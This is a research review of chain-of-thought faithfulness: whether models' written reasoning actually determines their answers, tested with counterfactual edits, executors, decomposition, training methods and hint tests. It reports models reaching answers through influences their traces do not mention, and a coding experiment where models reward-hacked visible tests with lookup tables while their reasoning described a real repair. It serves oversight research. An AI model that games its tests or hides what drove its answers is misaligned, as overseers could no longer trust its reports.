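Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from models' difficulty in applying the rule. The experiment alone can't establish this, because the tool both does the calculation for the model and prevents it from answering from the question. On code traces, the large Qwen models improved the most with the tool, which Somov and colleagues attribute to the tool blocking that shortcut. The tool also changes what the test measures, since a model now passes by copying the structure accurately into a tool call.

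The tool made answers follow the structure, but it did not make them more accurate. These are average accuracies across all 12 models, in percent:

| | Grading | Fact-checking | Table queries | Code traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives the answer | 28 | 59 | 49 | 40 |
| Tool computes the answer | 29 | 50 | 28 | 30 |

With the tool, every error in the structure carries over into the answer. A model without the tool could write a faulty query and still reach the right verdict by reading the table, so some of the accuracy lost by adding the tool had come from unfaithful answers.

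### Stronger instructions and preference training

The standard prompt includes no warning that the structure might be altered. Somov and colleagues also tried a version in which they mentioned this possibility and told the model to give the structure priority. In a stronger version, they called the structure the ultimate truth and told the model that it would be judged only on following it.

They also trained two models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred response in a pair. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edited structure and the other kept the original answer. The table shows F_Strong for both models.

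| Model and method | Grading | Fact-checking | Table queries | Code traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard prompt | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, strongest prompt | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, preference training | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, standard prompt | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, strongest prompt | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
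| Llama 3.1-8B, preference training | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

Preference training helped more consistently than prompting, but the gains were mostly modest. The clearest gain was Qwen3-8B's rise from 0.52 to 0.73 in grading. Llama's rise on code traces is uncertain because its score varied widely across three training runs (standard deviation 0.14).

On fact-checking, the training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its consistency with its own checklists (F_ID) from 0.72 to 0.93. But the model became no more likely to follow an edited checklist (F_Strong fell slightly, from 0.31 to 0.29). Someone who checked only whether its answers agreed with its checklists would have thought it had become much more faithful.

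The paper calls the effect of prompting limited, which is fair for these two models but not for some larger ones. On fact-checking, the strongest prompt raised F_Strong from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama 3.1-70B. Both models could apply the edited checklist but often did not until told to. On code traces, the same prompt made almost no difference for Qwen3-235B.

### Whether the model is correcting an error

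A model may have good reason to ignore an edit. Every counterfactual edit puts an error into a correct structure, while the evidence against it remains in the prompt. A person who found 12 × 3 = 40 in a colleague's working would correct it before going on. A careful model could likewise notice the error, give the true answer and be scored as unfaithful.

Somov and colleagues found that models followed corrections less often than counterfactual edits. If error correction explained all the failures, models would have followed corrections more often, because corrections make a wrong structure right. The difference was clearest in grading and table queries and smallest in fact-checking.

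However, the comparison is between different examples, because the researchers could make corrections only where the model had written a wrong structure, and counterfactual edits only where it had written a right one. The examples it got wrong are probably harder, and a model that struggled to write a query may also struggle to apply the correct one. Such a model can fail at the rule itself, as with the student who received a 6 despite having four True entries in the checklist. So the asymmetry is evidence that error correction isn't the whole explanation, but it can't show how large a part error correction plays.

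A fairer test would make both kinds of edit to the same examples. The protocol in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* is a step towards this because it edits every trace, whether or not the model's original answer was right.

For some uses, it hardly matters why a model ignores an edit. A teacher who changes a rubric item expects the grade to change, and loses control over the grade if the model keeps the old one. The reason matters a great deal for judging faithfulness, but a model that can write only a number after "Final grade" cannot explain why it ignored the edit.

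### Reasoning models that can object

Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode to make the models comparable, so their results don't show how a model behaves when it can think before answering. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models that could think first. Its benchmark has 7,186 items in seven areas, including code, mathematics, law and reviews of scientific papers. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that leads to a particular wrong answer. The researchers inserted this passage at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue.

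They kept only cases in which the passage disagreed with the model's own earlier conclusion. In these, a model counts as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- Without the passage, its reasoning and its answer agree.
- With the passage, everything from the passage to the answer agrees, or the model openly identifies the flaw when it changes course.
- The passage changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

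A correction therefore counts as an inconsistency only if the model doesn't acknowledge it. For example, the model fails if the inserted passage concludes that Ana has 34 pens left and the model answers 30 without comment. Under the published formula, though, a model that openly rejects the passage and returns to its original reasoning and answer seems to fail the last condition. This probably affects a minority of cases, since Han and colleagues found that most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion.

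Overall, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful cases, at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small had the lowest, at 26.1%. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

Only 24.2% of cases in code and 28.1% in mathematics were faithful, compared with 70.2% in law. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to repair a wrong step in code or mathematics before it can finish, which creates more chances for silent corrections. The quality of the insertions may also have contributed. Human reviewers checked ten insertions in each area, with two reviewers per insertion. Of the 20 verdicts in each area, 13 were favourable for code and 15 for mathematics, compared with at least 19 in every other area.

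The training method also seems to matter. Han and colleagues compared supervised-trained versions of two model families with versions that had also undergone reinforcement learning. Faithfulness was lower after reinforcement learning, falling from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. They point out that this kind of reinforcement learning mainly rewards the format and the final answer, so a model is not penalized for reaching a correct answer that its written reasoning contradicts.

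The scores depend on o3's judgments of what each piece of reasoning concluded and whether the tested model had identified the flaw. These judgments agreed well with those of human annotators, but a different model might classify some open corrections as silent, or the reverse. Han and colleagues call their results behavioural evidence because they don't examine the computation inside the models.

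Reasoning models often correct errors in their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text into nine models' own reasoning, using problems that all the models had solved. The models usually still reached the right answer. After an insertion, they often wrote something like "Wait, no" and rechecked the step, and a wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models. Paraphrasing the reasoning in a way that removed most expressions of doubt lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit.

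A test that checks only whether the final answer changed would score these recoveries as unfaithful. But if the model writes down the correction and then relies on it, the full trace still reflects how it reached the answer.

### Which part of the trace the answer follows

A reasoning model first thinks and then writes its answer separately, so an edit to the thinking can fail to affect the answer in two ways. The conclusion of the thinking may not depend on the steps before it, or the answer may not depend on the thinking. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes between these two cases.

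A model's answer can depend strongly on the conclusion written in its reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on questions about supplied documents. For two of the models, accuracy with only the last line of the reasoning was within 2 percentage points of accuracy with the whole trace. When the researchers replaced the right answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant document, the models gave that title as their answer in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases, although all the evidence was still available. The edit changed these answers, so they depended on the trace and were wrong because of it.

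The steps before the conclusion are harder to test, as *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) found with agents that had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then gave the agent one history with the reasoning it had written for the other.

Neither model moved the locked file when using its own reasoning. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, about as often as when the file was unlocked. But when the researchers edited only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, the move changed in just one pair. The rest of the trace still contained the original plan, which the agents appear to have followed.

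Editing a single step can therefore fail to reveal that the answer depends on the trace as a whole. The result also varied with the task. When the lock had changed since the start and the agent had to work out its current state, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in only 12 of 303 pairs, up from 7 without the swap.

Explicit arrows could make edits to a reasoning graph cleaner, because they show which later steps an edit should change. A program can recompute those steps only if a rule connects them to the edited step, as in arithmetic or code. Senatorov and colleagues report intervention-based measures for their executable graphs. A medical diagnosis or legal argument usually has no such rule, so two experts could disagree about what an edited premise implies.

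Researchers also need a way to place edited text inside the model's own reasoning. Han and colleagues report that closed models often have safeguards, such as signature checks, that make this difficult. When they put a flawed passage in the conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's writing. These edits are therefore much easier to make on open models than on the closed ones many people use.

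## Designs that make the answer depend on the graph

When someone edits a model's written steps, the answer often stays the same because the model can still work from the original question. Designers have tried three ways to prevent this. One is to hand the graph to an executor, which computes the answer without a language model. Another is to split the problem into parts and have the model answer each one in a separate context, where it can't see the rest. The third is to train the model so that its answer depends more on what it wrote.

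### Translating the problem into a program

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe an early system built around an executor. They start from a faulty chain-of-thought. John has 13 Lego sets, sells some for $15 each, buys 8 video games for $20 each and has $5 left. Asked how many sets remain, the model added up some dollar amounts, reached $200 and answered 0, a number that appeared nowhere in its working. (The answer is 2.)

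In their system, the language model only translates the question into a program. The program has comments, which break the question into smaller ones and record which depend on which. For the pens problem it might look like this:

| Comment (ignored by the executor) | Code (run by the executor) |
|---|---|
| 1. How many pens are in a box? (independent) | per_box = 12 |
| 2. How many boxes does Ana buy? (independent) | boxes = 3 |
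| 3. How many pens does she buy? (depends on 1, 2) | total = per_box × boxes |
| 4. How many does she give away? (independent) | given = 6 |
| 5. How many are left? (depends on 3, 4) | answer = total − given |

An ordinary Python interpreter then runs the code and returns 30. For other tasks, Lyu and colleagues used a logic language, a planning program or a small set of rules about family relationships, such as "the son of one's daughter is one's grandson".

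They tested the system with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Accuracy rose from 63.3% with ordinary chain-of-thought to 72.3% on GSM8K word problems, and from 48.5% to 58.9% on CLUTRR family stories. It fell from 72.5% to 63.0% on StrategyQA, whose questions depend more on factual knowledge than on calculation. Codex also made many syntax errors in the logic language used for StrategyQA.

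When Lyu and colleagues had Codex predict the program's result instead of running the program in the executor, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points. Removing the comments from the program changed accuracy little on three of the four datasets in that test, but lowered it sharply on the fourth, CLUTRR. The comments are the part that most people would read, yet nothing in the main experiments forced them to match the code. A comment could mention 3 boxes while the code set the number to 4, and the executor would calculate the answer using 4.

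Human raters also checked programs that had given the right answer, and judged more than 90% fully correct in mathematics but only 66.7% on StrategyQA. One program correctly concluded that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but relied on the false statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. The executor had applied the program exactly, so the error was in the grounding.

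### Two claims about an executor

If the system reports only what an executor returns from running the graph, the answer is guaranteed to come from the graph. Changing a number or an operation in the graph then changes the answer exactly as the rules require, so nobody has to test this by editing the graph.

Even when the answer comes from the graph, an executor can't guarantee that the graph shows why the model wrote it. Suppose a model remembers that the answer to the pens problem is 30 and then writes a program that produces 30. The program runs correctly and the reported answer comes from it, but the program doesn't show that the model chose those steps because it remembered the result. Lyu and colleagues likewise guarantee faithfulness only for the stage in which the executor solves the problem, and they call the translation stage "still opaque".

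*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes an audit for this problem. The models it studied wrote programs for constraint problems, where a solution must satisfy several conditions at once. A language model judge looks for a complete answer in the prose before the program and compares it with the program's output. In a separate prompt, the judge decides how much of the answer the program took from the prose. The easy case is a hardcoded program, which prints an answer it never computes. In a harder case, the program runs a real search, but the model has ordered the search so that it returns the answer already found in the prose, and running the program would reveal nothing unusual.

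In the example graphs that Senatorov and colleagues use for training, the last node must be an operation, so a graph can't simply hold the answer as a constant. If the answer is 30, for example, a model could still get around such a rule by adding 0 to 30.

A bad translation breaks grounding, but the executor still computes its answer from the graph. For example, an executor that wrongly receives 4 boxes and returns 42 has computed 42 from the graph it was given. Some descriptions of executors nonetheless make the guarantee of faithfulness depend on a correct translation, including that of *Logic-LM* (2023), a system that translates problems into logic for a solver.

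The guarantee weakens if a language model carries out part of the program. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Chain of Code, a method that mixes runnable code with pseudo-code that a language model emulates. Only the steps that the interpreter runs are certain to follow the written rules. VeriGraph has a similar limit, since executed code supplies the numbers in its claims but a model writes the sentences around them.

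### Answering parts of the problem in separate contexts

Many questions have no rule that a program could apply. For these, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tried limiting what the model sees at each step. Their method, factored decomposition, has three stages:

1. The model breaks the question into subquestions. A subquestion can refer to the answer of another one.
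2. The model answers each subquestion in a new context that doesn't contain the original question. The system feeds the answers back, and the model fills them into the subquestions that were waiting for them.
3. The model receives the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses a final answer.

For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generates a separate question about when each band formed. The answers are 1996 and 2004, so The Shins formed first.

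Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary chain-of-thought and with an intermediate method, in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context. They ran a model related to Claude 1.3 on 300 questions from each of four datasets. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and had the model rewrite the steps after it. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer.

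| | No reasoning | Chain-of-thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake (%) | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (points) | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Most of the gain in the second row appears even with a single context, so it came from the question-and-answer format. In the third row, using the format in a single context made the model more likely to adopt the user's wrong answer, and only separate contexts reduced that effect. None of the written reasoning that Radhakrishnan and colleagues examined mentioned the user's suggestion, so a reader would not have known that it had influenced the answer.

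The test with mistakes counts any change of answer as dependence, even a change to an answer that the faulty reasoning doesn't imply. It may also understate dependence, because some subquestions only gather background, and an error in one of them shouldn't change the answer. Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points compared with chain-of-thought. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them without fixing the wording.

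### What text between isolated agents can establish

Suppose one agent receives only the question "How many pens are in 3 boxes of 12?" and replies "36". A second agent receives only "Someone has 36 pens and gives away 6. How many are left?" If a researcher changes 36 to 40 in that message, the second agent should answer 34, because it has no other source for the number. The text passed between the agents therefore causally affects the answer. If the agents share no files or memory, a log of their messages contains everything one agent passed to another.

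Each agent's own computation stays hidden. The first agent may have multiplied 12 by 3, or it may have seen the question in training. If asked to explain its reply, it would produce another reasoning trace, whose faithfulness would also be in doubt. But the doubt now covers only one short step, which a calculator or a second agent can check independently.

The isolation can also be incomplete. Whoever writes the subquestions has seen the original question, including any suggestion from the user, and can pass that suggestion on through the wording. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect isolation to protect against the suggestion only if the subquestions omit it. Copies of the same model also have the same memory, so an agent might recognise a well-known problem from a fragment.

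The last stage is the weakest point in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' design because the final agent sees the original question again. They acknowledge that it can ignore the subanswers and answer the question directly. A stricter system would give the final agent only the last message, as in the pens example, or let a program combine the subanswers. Either change would require the subanswers to contain everything the final step needs.

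### Training models to write executable graphs

Structural Chain-of-Thought, a system by Senatorov and colleagues, combines an executor with training. In its format, the pens problem has three constant nodes (12, 3 and 6), a "mul" node that lists the first two as inputs, and a "sub" node that lists the product and the 6. GPT-4o wrote the example graphs for arithmetic, and the researchers checked that executing each one produced the known answer.

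After training on these examples, the model writes 16 graphs for each new problem, and reinforcement learning favours the ones with the highest reward. For arithmetic, the reward has three parts:

| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Format | 2 for a well-formed graph, −2 otherwise |
| Result | 3 if exact, 1 if within 10%, 0.5 if within 20%, and −0.5 or lower otherwise |
| Values | 1 for each value that also appears in the reference graph |

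A correct graph of the pens problem has five matching values and earns 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 points. If the model added the 6 pens instead of subtracting them, the result would be 42, but the graph would still earn 2 − 0.5 + 4 = 5.5 points. The reward for matching values is meant to discourage shortcuts, but it made no measurable difference on the altered GSM8K problems. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the four models, averaged 43.9% with the reward and 44.0% without it.

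For tasks that require a proof, the reward instead measures whether the graph uses the right facts and connects them as the reference proof does. The table shows the four models' average scores in percent. GSM8K+ is the version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic signs, and iGSM contains computer-generated word problems with many irrelevant details. On Entailment and ProofWriter, a model scores only if its whole proof matches the reference.

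| Training | GSM8K+ | iGSM | MATH | Entailment | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text examples | 24 | 49 | 40 | 4 | 48 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 8 | 32 | 61 | 0 | 10 |
| Graph examples | 33 | 47 | 14 | 9 | 48 |
| Graph examples, then graph rewards | 35 | 59 | 19 | 13 | 61 |

Graph training did best on every dataset except MATH, and its output was short. On iGSM, Qwen3-4B used an average of 233 tokens after graph training, compared with 1,423 after ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning gives graph training an advantage, because the paper's training details list a first round of training on examples only for the graph method, and ordinary reinforcement learning never rewarded a model for reproducing the reference proof.

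The advantage of graph training over free-text examples on iGSM also comes mostly from one weak model, Gemma 2 2B, which scored 57% with graph training and 21% with free text. Qwen3-4B scored 66% with graph training and 65% with free text.

Memorised solutions may help the free-text methods on MATH, but the low score probably also comes from the graph format. Its operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers and remainders, so the executor can't solve an equation or count arrangements. When a problem requires either, the model has to do that work before it writes the graph, so even a correct graph would record only the remaining arithmetic and leave out most of the reasoning.

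### Correct graphs with different answers beside them

In normal use, the system reports the executor's result. To study faithfulness, Senatorov and colleagues also trained models to state their own answer after the graph. They added two 3-point rewards, one for a correct stated answer and one for a stated answer that matched the graph's result.

After this training, Qwen3-4B's graphs on GSM8K+ gave the right result 44.29% of the time when executed, but its stated answers were right only 0.20% of the time. In 42.0% of cases, the stated answer was the correct answer to the original problem, in which the arithmetic signs have their usual meaning.

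If "×" is redefined in the pens problem so that 12 pens are left, the model would write a graph that the executor correctly evaluates to 12, but then state that 30 are left. The reader would see a valid graph followed by an answer that didn't come from executing it.

Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model recalled the original answers from its training data. They did not test whether it instead did ordinary arithmetic on the same graph, which would also give those answers. The similarity between 44.29% and 42.0% fits the arithmetic explanation well. Whenever the graph has the right structure, applying the usual meaning of the signs produces the original answer, so the two rates should be close, whereas recall gives no particular reason for them to match.

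Qwen3-4B's results before training also count against a simple explanation based on memory of GSM8K, because any memory it had of GSM8K was already there. With only two worked examples in the prompt, 21.22% of its stated answers were right under the new rules. After training on example graphs, this fell to 0.51%.

Changing the numbers in the problems would help separate the explanations. If Ana bought 5 boxes instead of 3, a recalled answer would still be 30, while ordinary arithmetic would give 54. This matters for faithfulness because a model that recalls 30 ignores its graph, while one that does ordinary arithmetic on the graph uses it but applies the wrong rules.

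It is also surprising that the rewards didn't correct this, since in the pens example an attempt loses 7 points for stating 30 instead of 12. But this kind of reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem. After training on example graphs, only 0.58% of Qwen3-4B's stated answers matched its own graph, and at that rate about nine in ten groups of 16 attempts would contain no match. Every attempt in such a group would lose the points for agreement, so the model would have no example of agreement to learn from.

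### How often the stated answer followed an edited graph

On the other datasets, the stated answers usually agreed with the graphs after training. Agreement can come at a high price, though. On MATH, the gap in accuracy between Qwen3-4B's graphs and its stated answers almost disappeared, but mainly because the stated answers got worse:

| Qwen3-4B, correct answers (%) | iGSM, graph | iGSM, stated | MATH, graph | MATH, stated |
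|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples in the prompt | 5.17 | 56.53 | 13.65 | 89.06 |
| After graph training with all rewards | 67.93 | 67.63 | 29.37 | 29.82 |

On iGSM, the graphs improved until they were as good as the stated answers. On MATH, the model's answers were correct at first but its graphs were poor, and the answers got worse until they were almost as poor as the graphs.

Senatorov and colleagues then edited the graphs and measured F_Strong, the share of cases in which the stated answer matches the graph both before and after the edit. These are averages over the four models, in percent:

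| Method | GSM8K+ | iGSM | MATH | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples in the prompt | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 28.8 |
| Graph examples | 0.0 | 44.0 | 21.4 | 49.4 |
| Graph examples, then graph rewards | 0.0 | 48.2 | 40.2 | 52.4 |

Training clearly helped on three datasets, and reinforcement learning nearly doubled the score on MATH. But the stated answer failed the test more often than it passed on iGSM and MATH, and it never passed on GSM8K+. The results on these three datasets don't fit the abstract's description of the trained models as tending to derive their answers from the graphs, unlike models that use ordinary chain-of-thought. The paper also reports no faithfulness score for free-text reasoning, so the contrast with ordinary chain-of-thought rests on earlier work.

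The iGSM figures should be read with some caution because the measures presumably cover different sets of examples. For Llama 3.2 3B, 97.71% of stated answers matched the graph before the edit and 65.68% after it. If both figures covered the same examples, at least 63% would have to match both times, but the reported F_Strong is 50.30%.

None of this affects someone who uses the executor's result and ignores the stated answer. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K+, the executor's result is right 44% of the time, and it certainly comes from the graph. The stated answers show that the model can write a correct graph while answering the same question in another way.

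### Three criteria for the flow of information

Training can also aim to make answers depend on the steps in ordinary chain-of-thought, which no executor can run. Prompting alone seems to have little effect. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary when judging whether 100 short texts were positive or negative. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the measured dependence of the answers on those steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

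Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, change the training itself. They treat the prompt P, the chain-of-thought C and the answer A as points on a route. Information that affects the answer should travel from P through C to A, and should not go straight from P to A. They set out three criteria:

- **Sufficiency:** the steps determine the answer. Formally, the conditional entropy H(A | C), which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the steps, is low. "I counted the pens and subtracted" fails because it leaves the answer open.
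- **Completeness:** the steps contain everything in the prompt that affects the answer. Formally, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, which means that someone who has read the steps learns nothing more about the answer from the prompt. If the prompt includes a friend's guess of 34, the steps reach 30 and the model answers 34, the steps are incomplete.
- **Necessity:** changing the steps changes the answer. A model that answers 30 whatever its steps contain fails this criterion.

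A trace can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the five correct nodes of the pens graph are sufficient for the answer, but not necessary if the model recalled it.

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate language model predict the answer from the steps alone and record its uncertainty. They tried two approaches for the other two criteria, completeness and necessity. The first blocks attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens. They block the answer's attention to the prompt when testing completeness, and to the steps when testing necessity. They then use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's distribution over answers differs from its normal one.

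The second approach uses gradients. For each token t, it calculates gₜ, a measure of how strongly a tiny change in the model's representation of that token would affect the answer. Then:

- direct effect = (sum of gₜ over the prompt) / (sum of gₜ over all tokens)
- necessity = (sum of gₜ over the steps) / (sum of gₜ over all tokens)

A faithful trace should have a low direct effect and high necessity. When the answer is short, these two shares add up to nearly 1, so each nearly determines the other. Both are also sums over tokens, so a longer chain may raise the necessity score through length alone.

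Jia and colleagues tested the measures on two models that had changed their answers after receiving a hint. Four other language models judged whether the written steps included an acknowledgment of the hint's influence. They found one in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so a good measure should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The entropy and gradient measures did, but the KL measure of necessity rated DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful, by a statistically significant margin. This is a weak test, because a measure that ranked the two models at random would be right half the time. It still shows that removing the steps and seeing how the answer changes can mislead, for instance when a model could have solved the problem without them.

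### Training that discourages shortcuts

Jia and colleagues left the rewards unchanged and altered how the model learns from them. They tried four methods:

- The update mask stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the training program calculates an update.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation alone but prevents the update from strengthening the direct connection.
- CoT Gradient lets only the tokens in the chain-of-thought contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
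- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes the prompt a less reliable shortcut.

All four apply only during training. The trained model can still read the prompt when it answers, so all four encourage the model to depend on the steps but, unlike an executor, don't force it to.

In the first experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adopted wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them in its steps. All four methods made the model mention the guess in its steps much more often. CoT Gradient also made the model clearly more accurate when the guess was wrong.

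In the second, models repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing a set of visible tests. They learned to cheat with a lookup table, which recognises each test input and returns the expected output, even though the published example prompt forbids this. By the end, nearly all the programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. Ordinary training produced models that cheated while their steps described a real repair. With CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT, the lookup table usually appeared in the steps as well. The gradient mask brought no such improvement, and none of the methods stopped the cheating.

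The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to a situation not seen in training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints. They compared only CoT Gradient with ordinary training, because the two masks need too much computation for a model of that size. Both models solved problems equally well without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. But when the model trained with CoT Gradient followed a hint, its steps showed some trace of the hint about 90% of the time, whereas such traces became rarer as ordinary training went on.

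Some of these measures are easy to satisfy. In the arithmetic experiment, the steps count as mentioning the guess if they contain its value, even if it appears as the result of a calculation. In the programming experiment, they count as revealing the cheating if they contain the lookup code. In one published example, the steps contain a general complaint that the program doesn't handle empty lists, followed by the lookup table, with no explanation of why the model chose it. Such steps are still useful because a monitor can catch the cheating from them. But a trace that contains the answer will score well on sufficiency however the model arrived at it.

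## Written steps compared with the model's internal computation

If the pens problem included the line "Answer key: 30", a model could copy the 30 and then write five correct nodes that lead to it. The graph would pass every check of its steps, as it would if the model had recalled the answer from training.

To look for such cases, researchers need evidence from outside the graph. Each kind of test leaves something open:

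| Test | What researchers measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Whether the steps mention a hint that changed the answer | Whether the model used the steps it did write |
| Step importance | How much a step changes the chance of the final answer | Whether the model used a step it would have written anyway |
| Early answer | How soon the final answer becomes predictable | Whether the later steps served as a check |
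| Internal states | What happens inside the network during a step | Whether that activity matches the reason the model wrote |

### Hint tests

Turpin, Michael and colleagues published an early hint test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added a bias to the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The bias changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

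Young ran a larger test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The 498 four-option questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

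A second classifier first searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The table shows how often, in percent, each classifier found an acknowledgment. Young tried each hint 5,976 times.

| Hint in the prompt | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
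| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data tags contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The Claude judge found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of all these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and showed no clear relationship with model size.

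The choice of classifier makes a large difference, especially for the professor hint. A model might write "The professor believes it's B, but I'll work it out myself" and then choose B. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgment, while the Claude judge must decide whether the answer depended on the hint. In the published rates, the ranking of models also changes between the two classifiers, although Young states that it stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh under the Claude judge to first under the other classifier, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth.

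Chance may also have lowered some of the acknowledgment rates. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a model that was guessing could switch to the hinted option by luck and have no influence to acknowledge. A sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to first place, produced 186 switches. If as many of the switches with the earlier-conversation hint were due to chance, the models acknowledged about half of the switches that the hint caused, rather than 35.5%.

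The wording of the hints also affects acknowledgment rates. Young adapted his hints from work by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, who reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

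People who read only the final response would miss most acknowledgments. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but in only 28.6% of their final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but a short reply to a multiple-choice question may just leave out the reasoning.

### Why a missing mention is only partial evidence

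A trace can leave out one influence and still describe others accurately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many parts, so any short account in ordinary language must omit some of it. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed a hint test counted as faithful under other measures. Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mentioned the hint much more often when they could use more computation to answer.

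Under the information-flow criteria, a trace that omits an influential hint is incomplete, but its steps may still be necessary for the answer. The omission is a serious fault if the reader needs to know about that influence. For example, a teacher who wants to know whether a model copied from the answer key can't find out from an accurate account of its arithmetic.

Hint tests can also miss the hardest cases, where the hint points to the right answer and leaves no error for a verifier to catch. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so a trace that reached the hinted answer usually had to contain an error or a gap, which a good verifier could catch without knowing about the hint. Young cites a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones when solving logic puzzles. An unacknowledged helpful hint is harder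 to interpret, because the model might have solved the puzzle without it.

### Judged and measured importance of a step

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader can tell from the text which steps mattered. They first measured each step's importance by rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning.

Let s be the problem and the steps written so far, and a the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, reaches the same final answer as in the original trace. Q(s, a) is that probability once step a is in place. The step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the difference:

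A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

They estimated these probabilities by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point. With 50 runs, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences could be noise. They therefore counted a step as consequential only if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

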